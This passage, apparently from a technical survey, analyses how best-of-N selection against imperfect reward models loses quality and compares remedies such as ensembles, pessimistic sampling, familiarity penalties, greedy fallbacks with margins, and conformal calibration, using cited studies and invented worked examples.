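Marking down uncertain samples prevented most of the loss in several experiments, but it works only against errors that the uncertainty estimate detects. A wrong answer keeps its high score if every available scorer overrates it, or if it looks like an ordinary answer.

Researchers call this approach pessimism. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a system that learns from a fixed set of past data can't check how well an untried action would work. A pessimistic system therefore judges each action by a cautious estimate of its value. For best-of-N, the estimate is

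cautious score = proxy reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The program returns the candidate with the highest cautious score. The next table shows three candidates with invented values.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Uncertainty | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | **9** | 4 | −16 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 7 | **6** | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 | **3** |

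Ordinary best-of-N returns A. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers A's score by five points and B's by only one, so B is selected. B remains the choice for any λ between 0.5 and 3.75. With λ = 5, the selected answer is C, which is mediocre but has a reliable score.

Suppose no score is wrong by more than its penalty, λ × uncertainty. Then the chosen answer is at least as good as its cautious score, which is at least as high as every other candidate's cautious score. The chosen answer can therefore be worse than another candidate by at most twice that candidate's penalty. With λ = 1, for example, it can be at most two points worse than B, however much the scorer overrates A. The same limit applies to the greedy output if it is in the pool, so the loss against greedy decoding is small when the uncertainty of the greedy output's score is small.

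Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the least reliable score. A policy optimised on the scores alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking an option at random. Taking the known size of each error into account cut this to 0.15%. They also note that ignoring the uncertainty can give a higher reward when the scores happen to be accurate. Their work concerns training a model, not choosing among samples, and a real scorer's error sizes aren't known.

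### Several reward models instead of one

One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of such a group, called an ensemble:

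- the mean score;
- the lowest score that any member gives;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean.

The next table applies these to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member doubts it | 9, 8, 1 | 6.0 | 1 | −0.3 | 2 |
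| Fairly good | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| All members overrate it | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 | 7 | 7.6 | 1 |

If the pool contains only the first two answers, the mean selects the bad one and the two cautious rules select the good one. When the third answer is added, all three rules select it, although it is the worst answer.

The variance is in squared units, so doubling every score quadruples the penalty but only doubles the mean. A value of λ that suits one group of reward models may therefore be far too large or too small for another. Using the lowest score requires no λ, but it can be overly cautious, because one reward model that wrongly gives an answer a low score can rule it out.

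#### What the ensembles gained

In the main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The ensemble had five 44-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model measured true quality. Coste and colleagues ran the experiment with accurate training labels and again with 25% of them reversed.

With accurate labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and none showed over-optimisation. With reversed labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. Quality again did not decline when using the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell when using the mean. Groups of four or five reward models did better than groups of three, and the variance penalty worked over a wide range of λ.

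These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The study also has no greedy baseline. It makes the comparison at 12,500 samples, where the outputs a single reward model selects have already become worse, so part of the improvement comes from avoiding a loss that using fewer samples would also have avoided.

#### Errors that every member shares

Suppose ensemble member i gives an answer the score V + S + Eᵢ, where V is true quality, S is an error that all members share and Eᵢ is that member's own error. Averaging over many members removes most of Eᵢ but none of S, and taking the lowest score doesn't remove S either. S also has no effect on the variance, because it shifts every member's score by the same amount. An answer with a large positive S can therefore have a high score and low variance.

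Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same examples, including the same reversed labels. Only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples differed, so the models could easily have shared errors. Even so, the cautious rules showed no decline up to 12,500 samples, which suggests that errors specific to individual models caused most of the loss in this experiment.

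Human judgements may be a harder test than random reversals, which don't favour any particular kind of answer. Annotators may consistently overrate long or confident answers, and every ensemble member would learn that preference. Yu and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Coste and colleagues also trained the language model against the ensembles. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. This is possibly because training can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-12,500, whose KL divergence is about 8.4 nats, and so reach more of the outputs that all members overrate.

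With noisy labels, training on the mean score made the ensemble members' disagreement about 2.5 times as large, while training with the variance penalty increased it by about 20%. Part of the rise in the mean score therefore came from outputs that only some members overrated, which the penalty is meant to discourage.

### Limiting the whole distribution

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, limits how much selection can increase the probability of any answer. It needs only one reward model and doesn't estimate the uncertainty of individual answers.

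1. Draw N answers from the model and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − c)/β, or zero if its score is below the cut-off c. Choose c so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of N answers one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − c)/(highest possible score − c), and never accept one that scores below c.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more random sample.

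The setting β controls how cautious the selection is. A larger β makes selection weaker, the opposite of its effect in soft best-of-N. The next table uses the four answers to the prime-number question with β = 0.2, which puts the cut-off at 0.53. It assumes that the model can give only these four answers and that all are equally likely.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Correct? | Weight | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Share of returned answers |
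|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.88 | No | 1.75 | 74% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.80 | Yes | 1.35 | 57% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.71 | Yes | 0.90 | 38% | 22% |
| 7 | 0.35 | No | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The returned answer is right 56% of the time, or 60% at the best β. Soft best-of-N reaches 54% at its best temperature. The improvement comes from excluding the lowest-scored answer completely. The overrated answer is still the most likely to be returned, because the weight depends only on the score.

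#### Why the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence

With enough samples, the procedure draws from the distribution that maximises

average proxy reward − β × chi-squared divergence.

The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage measure from the earlier analysis, applied here to the distribution of selected answers instead of an ideal one. C equals 1 for random sampling and grows as selection concentrates on rare answers.

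If the scorer's typical error on ordinary samples is ε, its average error on the selected answers is at most √C × ε. The algorithm is pessimistic in the sense that it penalises C, which limits the harm the scorer's errors can do, wherever they occur.

When scores run from 0 to 1, the pessimistic rule can make an answer at most (1 + β)/β times as probable as it was before selection, which is 11 times when β = 0.1. In the earlier example, 1% of samples were wrong but outscored everything else, and best-of-64 returned one of them 47% of the time. The pessimistic rule would return one at most 11% of the time for any N. A KL penalty of the same strength gives an exponential rule like soft best-of-N, which can make an answer up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable.

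#### What the guarantee promises

Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough for the chosen β, the shortfall from the ideal is at most about

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β,

where C is now the coverage of the ideal. N does not appear in this formula, so more samples can't make the guarantee worse. With β = ε/√C, all three terms are equal and the total matches the limit on every selection rule, apart from a constant factor.

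For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the values used earlier for best-of-N, the sum is about 0.09. The corresponding figure for best-of-N was 0.19 at the best N and 1.00 at N = 10,000. The omitted constants make the exact values unreliable, but of the two guarantees, only best-of-N's eventually becomes worthless as N grows.

Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but they explain in a footnote that quality can still fall as N grows. If the algorithm does better than its guarantee at a small N, quality may later decline to the guaranteed level, but not below it. The best β depends on ε and C, which are generally unknown.

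The same reasoning limits the loss relative to a random sample. Random sampling has no penalty, so the rule departs from it only if the average proxy reward rises by at least β × (C − 1)/2, with C measured for the selected answers. If β is at least ε, that rise is enough to keep the average true quality within 2ε of a random sample's, provided N is large enough for the procedure to reach its target distribution.

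With ε = 0.01, the largest possible loss is two points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with five for best-of-16. If greedy decoding is three points better than a random sample on that prompt, the rule's output can still be five points worse than greedy decoding. A very large β doesn't help, because the rule then returns a random sample.

#### Results against best-of-N

The next table shows results on GSM8K with the weakest and strongest of four reward models. Each figure is the change in accuracy relative to a random sample, with a budget of 8,192 samples.

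| Model that wrote the answers | OpenAssistant: best-of-N | OpenAssistant: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-N | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak reward model, pessimism removed the loss for all four language models. On MATH, it turned a 20% loss for Mistral-7B into a 10% gain. With the strong reward model, whose scores are more reliable, pessimism did slightly worse than best-of-N in three cases and much worse for Mistral-7B.

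The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues report the best β for each case but keep N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. They found that the two rules performed similarly when N was also well chosen. They point out that best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are only right or wrong, so their algorithm may help more when graders also judge the quality of a proof.

The pessimistic rule can avoid doing worse than a random sample and still do worse than greedy decoding. With the OpenAssistant scorer, the two Phi-3 models gained less than 1% over a random sample. If greedy decoding had even a fraction of the lead over random sampling on these models that Song and colleagues measured for Qwen2-7B, it would beat the pessimistic rule.

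### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each answer without training more reward models. They call their method caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching situations where its predictions are poor, since these are probably new. Caution treats the same kind of prediction error as a reason to distrust an answer's score.

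The method has three steps.

1. The language model writes answers to a set of training questions. Nobody needs to mark them as right or wrong.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for these answers. The features are the numbers that the reward model computes after its first ten layers.
3. For each new candidate, the program measures how far the predictor's output is from the reward model's actual features. The squared distance is the penalty, which the program subtracts from the proxy reward.

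The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it was trained on and less accurate on unusual ones. For each answer, the method adds computation of the same order as scoring it once, so it needs less computation than an ensemble of five reward models of the same size.

In the experiments, λ ranges from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). The settings table gives λ = 0.8 for the main experiments, but one passage in the text gives 0.2. Only 0.8 fits the main GSM8K result, since accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% with λ = 0.8 and 72.5% with λ = 0.2.

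#### Results at 512 samples

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions. They then tested it with the same three benchmarks, language model and OpenAssistant reward model as in their experiments that didn't mark down uncertain samples.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
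| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy by almost ten points at N = 512. The result is higher than the reward model's peak of 79.3% without the penalty, so the penalty helped more than choosing a better N would have. The average random sample was right at most about 77% of the time, so selecting with the penalty was at least four points better. It is unknown whether it beat greedy decoding, because greedy decoding's lead over a random sample varies so much between models.

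Yu and colleagues overstate two of their results. In their table, accuracy with caution on GSM8K peaks at 82.6% and falls to 81.1% at N = 512, although they write that it keeps rising with N. They also report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the improvement is 13.4%.

#### How much of the gain comes from formatting?

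The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to put the final number after a particular marker. Answers that don't follow this format are unlike most of the predictor's training examples, so they get a large penalty. The wrong laundry answer, which didn't follow the format, fell from first to 996th of 1,000 when the penalty was added. The short, correct answer to the other question rose from 976th to first.

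In another problem, Mandy borrows $100 at 2% interest a month for three months and owes $106. The reward model gave a high score to an answer that treated the rate as annual, made an arithmetic mistake, arrived at $105 and omitted the marker. With the penalty, a correct answer in the required form scored higher.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out badly formatted answers explains part of the penalty's success on easier problems. A few lines of code could do this filtering directly, by discarding every candidate without a final answer in the right place before the reward model chooses. They don't report how this simpler filter compares with the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point gain needs a trained predictor.

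The results show that the penalty depends on meaningful features. When the predictor was trained to reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution.

A predictor with lower training error doesn't necessarily give a better penalty. The larger designs reproduced the training features with about half the error of the simpler ones, but led to lower accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that the larger predictors had also become good at reproducing the features of unusual answers.

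### Why did ignoring the reward model work best?

On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting samples by the penalty alone gave the correct answer twice as often as selecting by the penalty and reward model together. If the two weights sum to one, as the labels suggest, the combined score used a weight of λ = 0.8 for the penalty and only 0.2 for the reward model.

The penalty acted more like a second scorer that ranks answers by how familiar they look than like an accurate uncertainty estimate. An accurate estimate would have been large wherever the reward model overrated an answer. It would have cancelled those errors, and the combined score would have been at least as good as the penalty alone. On this benchmark, familiarity was a better guide to correctness than the reward model's score.

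Selecting for familiarity also beat random choice by at least about five points, since the reward model's peak accuracy of 17.3% is, apart from noise, at least as high as that of a random sample. This selection still used some of what the reward model had learned, because the penalty uses the model's internal features, which can be informative even when its final score is misleading.

Yu and colleagues suggest that hard, unfamiliar questions make the reward model rely on superficial signs of quality, such as length. Formatting may again be part of the explanation. If so, a penalty that favours recognisable final answers would help considerably without detecting any reasoning errors.

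The best weight was therefore λ = 0.8 on GSM8K and λ = 1 on the two harder benchmarks. As with softer selection, a developer can find the best weight only by testing against correct answers. A developer who calibrated on GSM8K and then used the system on BIG-Bench Hard would have lost half of the available accuracy.

### Is a limit on the whole distribution too cautious?

Yu and colleagues call Huang and colleagues' algorithm overly conservative because it restrains all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Adam Block is an author of both papers.

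Suppose 1% of the model's samples are right and the scorer is perfect, giving right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Best-of-512 returns a right answer 99.4% of the time. The pessimistic algorithm with β = 0.1 does so only 11% of the time, however many samples it draws, because it can't make any answer more than about 11 times as likely as it was under the model. A developer who knew the scorer was perfect would choose a much smaller β, but the algorithm has no way to detect this.

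Huang and colleagues showed that no rule can guarantee much more when a developer knows only the scorer's average error. To do better, a method needs information about which answers the scorer overrates. Caution gets this information from the predictor's error, so it fails if that error is unrelated to the scorer's.

Yu and colleagues support their method with a theorem, which rests on a much simpler model.

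- Each answer is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the model's answers follow a bell curve in that space.
- True quality is a linear function of a few of these dimensions.
- The reward model is exactly right about those dimensions but also responds to others that have no effect on quality.
- The predictor learns only from answers that vary in the relevant dimensions, so its error measures how far an answer extends into the irrelevant ones.

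Under these assumptions, the advantage of marking down uncertain samples over best-of-N grows with N, and the share of the possible quality that this method misses approaches zero. The paper describes the setting as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language.

The theorem assumes that the proxy's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality. In this mild case, quality doesn't fall as N grows even without a penalty, so the theorem is little evidence that penalising uncertain samples prevents over-optimisation. If the errors and true quality have equal spreads, best-of-N without a penalty achieves 71% of the best possible gain at every N, and the theorem shows that a penalty can recover the rest.

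The assumptions also guarantee that unfamiliar features never make an answer better. In the experiments, unlike in the theorem, the predictor learns from the language model's ordinary answers, including wrong and badly written ones.

Evidence from direct comparison is limited. Yu and colleagues compared caution with chi-squared sampling, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson on one benchmark, GSM8K, with one language model, and report that caution was the most robust. Combining caution with any of the other methods gave about the same stability as caution alone.

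The two teams' separate results don't show a clear winner either. With an OpenAssistant scorer on GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism was 5.2% better than a random sample for Llama-3-3B. Caution was at least 5% better, and possibly much better, for Llama-3.2-3B. The teams used different OpenAssistant models and different numbers of samples.

### Typical answers that are wrong

Marking down unusual answers helps only if wrong answers are unusual more often than right ones. Suppose a penalty is strong enough to remove every answer it flags as unusual, and the program picks at random from the rest. The next table shows two invented questions.

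| | Routine question | Question that needs an uncommon method |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that are right | 70% | 10% |
| Right answers removed as unusual | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong answers removed as unusual | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy among the remaining answers | 81% | 5% |

On the routine question, the penalty mostly removes careless mistakes. On the other, it removes most of the correct answers and halves the accuracy.

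Caution's predictor has no information about which of its training answers are correct. At least 23% of the model's random samples on the GSM8K test questions are wrong, and the share is probably similar for the training questions. The predictor learns to treat a wrong answer as familiar if the mistake is common and the answer is neatly presented. An ensemble has the same weakness when its members all give high scores to the same common mistake. Its members may also disagree most about a correct answer that uses a method missing from their training data.

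Even a very good detector of overrated answers may only delay the loss. The earlier scorer picks a right answer 90% of the time, unless the samples include one of the 1% that are wrong but outscore all others. If a penalty catches 90% of these overrated answers and has no other effect, one sample in 1,000 is still badly overrated, and accuracy with N samples is 0.9 × 0.999ᴺ.

| N | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Greedy decoding |
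|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| 64 | 47.3% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| 256 | 6.9% | 69.7% | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 33.1% | 83.5% |

With the penalty, selection becomes worse than greedy decoding at N = 75 instead of N = 8. Catching 99% of the overrated answers would raise this threshold to about N = 750. A developer who tested the penalty only up to N = 64 would see a large improvement and might conclude that the problem was solved.

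## Can the greedy output serve as a fallback?

The greedy output can serve as a fallback, but this prevents losses only if the rule for choosing a sample over it accounts for how wrong the proxy's scores can be. Khalaf and colleagues use "hedging" for a different method, which moves the result towards a random sample rather than the greedy output.

A greedy fallback requires only one extra output per prompt. This section compares four rules for using it, from the simplest to the most demanding. Because direct experiments are scarce, the comparison relies on short derivations and invented examples. The closest published tests use a majority vote or an earlier draft as the default answer.

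### Adding the greedy output to the pool

The first rule adds the greedy output to the N samples and returns whichever scores highest. The winner's proxy reward is then never lower than the greedy output's, but its true quality can still be lower if the proxy overrates it. In the prime-number example, suppose greedy decoding gives 8 with a correct list and scores 0.80. The rule still returns the wrong answer, which scores 0.88.

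A larger pool makes this worse. In the example where 1% of samples are wrong but outscore everything else, 47% of pools of 64 contain such a sample. Adding the greedy output to those pools doesn't change the result. Even if adding it made the choice from every other pool correct, accuracy would be 53%, compared with 83.5% for greedy decoding alone.

### Returning it part of the time

The second rule returns the greedy output with probability q and the best-of-N winner otherwise. If G is the average quality of greedy decoding and B that of best-of-N, the average under this rule is

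q × G + (1 − q) × B = G + (1 − q) × (B − G).

The difference from greedy decoding, whether a loss or a gain, is multiplied by 1 − q. With q = 0.8, a ten-point loss or gain shrinks to two points.

The rule makes bad outcomes less frequent but no less severe. In the earlier example with ten prompts, best-of-64 averaged 66 against 60 for greedy decoding but lost 55 points on one prompt. With q = 0.5, the average is 63, and that prompt still loses 55 points half the time. A developer who knew which method was better on average would set q to 0 or 1, so mixing makes sense only as a hedge when the developer doesn't know.

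### Requiring a margin

The third rule keeps the greedy output unless another candidate outscores it by a set margin. Without a margin, the comparison favours the highest-scoring sample, because the winner's curse inflates that sample's score but not the greedy output's.

Suppose every score is within ε of true quality. Let U_g and V_g be the greedy output's score and true quality, and U_c and V_c those of the candidate. If the rule leaves the greedy output only when U_c ≥ U_g + 2ε, then

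V_c ≥ U_c − ε ≥ U_g + ε ≥ V_g.

The first step holds because the scorer overrates the candidate by at most ε, and the last because it underrates the greedy output by at most ε. The new output is therefore never worse than the greedy one. The rule may miss small improvements, but if some candidate is better than the greedy output by 4ε or more, its score will be at least 2ε higher and the rule will switch.

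Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, prove a related result for a program that decides whether to return the current answer, return a fallback or continue computing. The program makes the best choice if the true gap between the best and second-best actions is more than twice the largest error in their estimated values. They also let the error limit differ between actions. With separate limits, the margin rule would replace the greedy output g with a candidate c only if U_c − ε_c > U_g + ε_g, where U is the estimated value and ε is its error limit. A candidate with a less reliable score therefore needs a larger lead.

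The proof is of little use when answers are either right or wrong. If quality is 0 or 1 and every score is off by less than 0.5, every right answer already outscores every wrong one. If some scores are off by 0.5 or more, the margin is at least 1, which is the whole range of the scores, so the rule almost always keeps the greedy output.

#### A pass/fail version

A more useful version of the fallback is possible when the proxy is a set of tests that a program either passes or fails. The selector returns the greedy output if it passes, otherwise the first sample that passes, and the greedy output if none does. If the tests accept every correct program, this rule never replaces a correct greedy output with an incorrect one.

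In the earlier example with Llama-3-8B on HumanEval, greedy decoding was right 58.5% of the time. With tests that accept 40% of wrong programs, selection among samples could not exceed 53.8%, however many it drew. Under the fallback rule, the right greedy outputs all survive. Of the 41.5% that are wrong, the tests catch 60%, and a passing sample replaces them. If those samples were also right 53.8% of the time, accuracy would reach

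58.5% + 41.5% × 0.6 × 53.8% = 71.9%.

The actual figure would be lower, since samples are probably wrong more often on problems that greedy decoding fails, but it couldn't be lower than 58.5%. So although selecting with these imperfect tests never beat greedy decoding without the rule, it never does worse with the rule. This protection is weaker if the tests reject some correct programs, because the rule may then discard a correct greedy output.

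#### Why the margin must grow with N

Errors that follow a bell curve have no fixed limit ε, and the largest error in a pool tends to grow with N. Let M be the largest of N such errors, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For any positive t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t × M)] ≤ N × exp(t²σ²/2),

so E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

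E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

Liang and Kawaguchi give the same growth rate, σ√(log N), without the constant. The actual average is somewhat below the bound at ordinary pool sizes, about 2.3σ for N = 64.

The largest error in a particular pool can easily exceed the average, so the average is not a safe margin. If the errors of the samples and the greedy output are independent, the margin in the last column of the table keeps the chance of choosing an output worse than the greedy one to at most 5% per prompt. The difference between a sample's error and the greedy output's error then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the chance that this difference exceeds the margin for any of N samples is at most N times the chance for one.

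| N | Bound on the expected largest error | Margin for at most a 5% chance of a worse output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 16 | 2.4σ | 3.9σ |
| 64 | 2.9σ | 4.5σ |
| 256 | 3.3σ | 5.0σ |

If the scores are noisy, this protection gives up much of the improvement from selection. Suppose scoring errors and true quality have the same standard deviation, σ, and the greedy output is 0.5σ better than the average sample. The highest-scoring of 64 samples then beats the greedy output's score by about 2.8σ on average, so requiring a margin of 4.5σ keeps the greedy output about nine times in ten. Selection without a margin would have improved average quality by 1.2σ over the greedy output.

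A margin can also make the result worse. In the example with 1% overrated wrong answers, suppose that only those answers lead by more than the margin. The rule then returns the greedy output when a pool of 64 contains no overrated answer, which happens 53% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Accuracy is 44%, compared with 47% for ordinary best-of-64, because the margin rejects the modest leads, which mostly belonged to good answers, but not the large leads of the overrated ones.

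### Setting the margin on labelled prompts

The fourth rule uses a measurement instead of assumptions about the errors. A developer collects prompts for which the true quality of both the greedy output and the best-of-N winner is known, then counts how often switching to the winner makes the output worse at each possible margin. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 prompts whose answers are either right or wrong.

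| | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins (wrong greedy output, right replacement) | 110 | 45 |
| Losses (right greedy output, wrong replacement) | 40 | 9 |
| Ties after switching | 250 | 66 |
| Ties because the greedy output stays | 600 | 880 |
| Change in accuracy | +7.0 points | +3.6 points |
| Losses as a share of all prompts | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Losses as a share of switched prompts | 10.0% | 7.5% |

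The smaller margin gives higher accuracy. The larger one corrects 65 fewer wrong answers and spoils 31 fewer right ones, so it is better only if spoiling a right answer does more than 2.1 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good.

#### What the guarantee means

Suppose the developer wants at most 2% of prompts to get a worse output. Picking the smallest margin whose measured share of worse outputs is below 2% would be slightly too optimistic, because some margins look safe by luck. This is another winner's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing the boldest policy that still looks safe.

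A method called conformal risk control corrects for it. With k losses among n labelled prompts, the developer chooses the smallest margin for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

The extra 1 counts the next prompt as a loss. In the example, the smaller margin gives 41/1,001 = 4.1% and fails, while the larger one gives 10/1,001 = 1.0% and passes. The chance that the next prompt gets a worse output is then at most 2%, averaged over all the sets of labelled prompts the developer might have drawn.

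Prinster and colleagues explain that the standard method needs a loss that never increases as the setting becomes safer. The share of all prompts made worse by switching from the greedy output meets this condition, because a larger margin doesn't change which candidate scores highest and can only cancel switches. The share of switched prompts made worse doesn't meet it, since a very large margin may leave only switches to greatly overrated answers.

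A developer who wants confidence in one particular margin, instead of an average over possible calibrations, can use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on its loss rate. For nine losses in 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper limit is about 1.6%. Even if a margin produces no losses, the developer needs 230 labelled prompts to show with 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%.

A rule can do worse than greedy decoding on only a small share of all prompts and still be wrong on most of the prompts where it changes the output. For example, a rule that switches away from the greedy output on 2% of prompts and is wrong every time still meets a 2% limit on errors across all prompts. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, found a similar problem when calibrating thresholds for accepting a model's solutions. In simulations, the standard procedure set a threshold that missed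 its error target in at most 0.3% of calibrations. But it usually set no threshold, and in the worst case 69% of the thresholds it did set missed the target, mostly by a small amount.

#### When a change of prompts breaks it

The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose all nine losses in the example came from 100 hard prompts. If hard prompts later make up half of the traffic instead of a tenth, the overall loss rate rises from 0.9% to 4.5%, more than twice the 2% limit. Even if the mix of prompts stays the same, the limit applies only to the average across all prompts, and users with hard prompts face a loss rate of 9%.

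Balaji measured how often such changes matter by setting thresholds on GSM8K for seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, then applying them to six other benchmarks and sets of logic tasks. Accepted answers were wrong more often than the target error rate in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 easier combinations. On the new tasks, the error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate among all answers, so the thresholds had lost nearly all their value.

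Changing N also breaks the guarantee. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single random samples and then applied them to the highest-scored of up to 32. For one scorer used with Qwen3-4B, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. The threshold must therefore be calibrated on the highest-scored answers to the labelled prompts, chosen from pools of the same size. When Balaji recalibrated this way at N = 32, the guarantee held again, but in three of four cases the procedure accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average. Those calibrations had only 74 or 122 problems, so a larger labelled set might let the procedure accept more answers.

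### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning face a similar choice in safe policy improvement, where they use data from a working policy to improve it without trying new actions in the real world. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a policy that copies the old one wherever the data leave too much uncertainty and departs from it elsewhere. They prove a guarantee relative to the old policy, and their method also outperformed existing algorithms on average in randomly generated test problems.

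A later version, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), replaces the strict choice between copying the baseline and departing from it with a limit on the total departure. When the new policy moves probability from one action to another, each unit moved counts toward the limit in proportion to the uncertainty about the actions involved.

With the greedy output as the old policy, this becomes a version of the second rule in which q depends on the prompt. If the scores of the greedy output and the winner may be wrong by up to e_g and e_c, a winner that scores at least as high as the greedy output can be worse by at most e_g + e_c. Switching with probability at most b/(e_g + e_c) therefore keeps the expected loss on any prompt within a budget of b. For b = 0.1 and e_g = 0.05, the rule can switch half the time if e_c is 0.15, but only a tenth of the time if e_c is 0.95.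 A fixed q can't guarantee that the expected loss stays within b unless the errors are known.

The comparison is limited because a program choosing among answers to a new prompt has no true scores for any of them. In reinforcement learning, the data contain actual results of the old policy's actions, often many for the same situation. Without such results, the program must get e_g and e_c from another source, such as the disagreement between reward models.

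Sometimes the old policy is unknown, for example when people made the decisions in the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that an estimate of the old policy is enough to keep a guarantee, with little loss of performance in the paper's tests. The greedy output needs no such estimate, but a default such as the model's most common answer does, because a limited number of samples may not show which answer is most common.

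Prinster and colleagues' method limits how many times more probable any action can be under a new policy than under a safe one, and uses data from the safe policy to calibrate this limit to a chosen level of risk. Greedy decoding can't be the safe policy because it gives every output except one a probability of zero, so any finite limit on the ratio would exclude all the alternatives. Random sampling could be the safe policy, but the safety guarantee would then relate to random samples, not to the greedy output.

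### Experiments with a default answer

In the most direct test, a verifier made the results worse when it could overrule a good default. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B on planning disaster-response work by combining 26 software tools. Each model wrote many plans for each of 183 tasks, and the default was the most common plan. A language-model verifier then read the tool specifications and chose among the three most common plans.

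Over nine sets of plans, the verifier corrected 90 wrong defaults but replaced 175 right ones with wrong ones, a net loss of 85, or about 5% of all cases. When the default was wrong but one of the three plans was right, the verifier chose the right one 49.7% of the time, compared with 36% for a random choice. It still caused a net loss because the default was usually right, so there were more right answers to replace than wrong ones to correct.

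The condition for a gain is simple. If the default is right with probability A, overruling it raises accuracy only if

(1 − A) × share of wrong defaults corrected > A × share of right defaults spoiled.

Liang and Kawaguchi derive the same condition for revising a draft, with a penalty for the extra computation added to the right-hand side. Greedy decoding with Qwen2-7B is right 83.5% of the time on GSM8K. To improve on that accuracy, a selector must correct a share of the wrong greedy outputs more than five times as large as the share of right ones it spoils.

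Chen and colleagues also tested a kind of margin, letting the verifier overrule the default only when the vote between the two most common plans was close. This prevented most of the harm but gave no reliable gain. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results gained four cases, but choosing it on other runs led to a net loss of one. Their margin measures support for the default, whereas the third rule measures the candidate's lead in score, so the result is only indirect evidence about that rule.

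Liang and Kawaguchi measured what a fallback adds to a system that can already decide when to stop. On mathematics problems, the system chose between the answer the verifier scored highest, a majority vote and drawing more samples. On other reasoning questions, it chose between the latest draft, an earlier one and another revision. Removing the fallback lowered the success rate, after a small deduction for the computation used, by 0.6 points on the mathematics problems and 1.0 on the other questions. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

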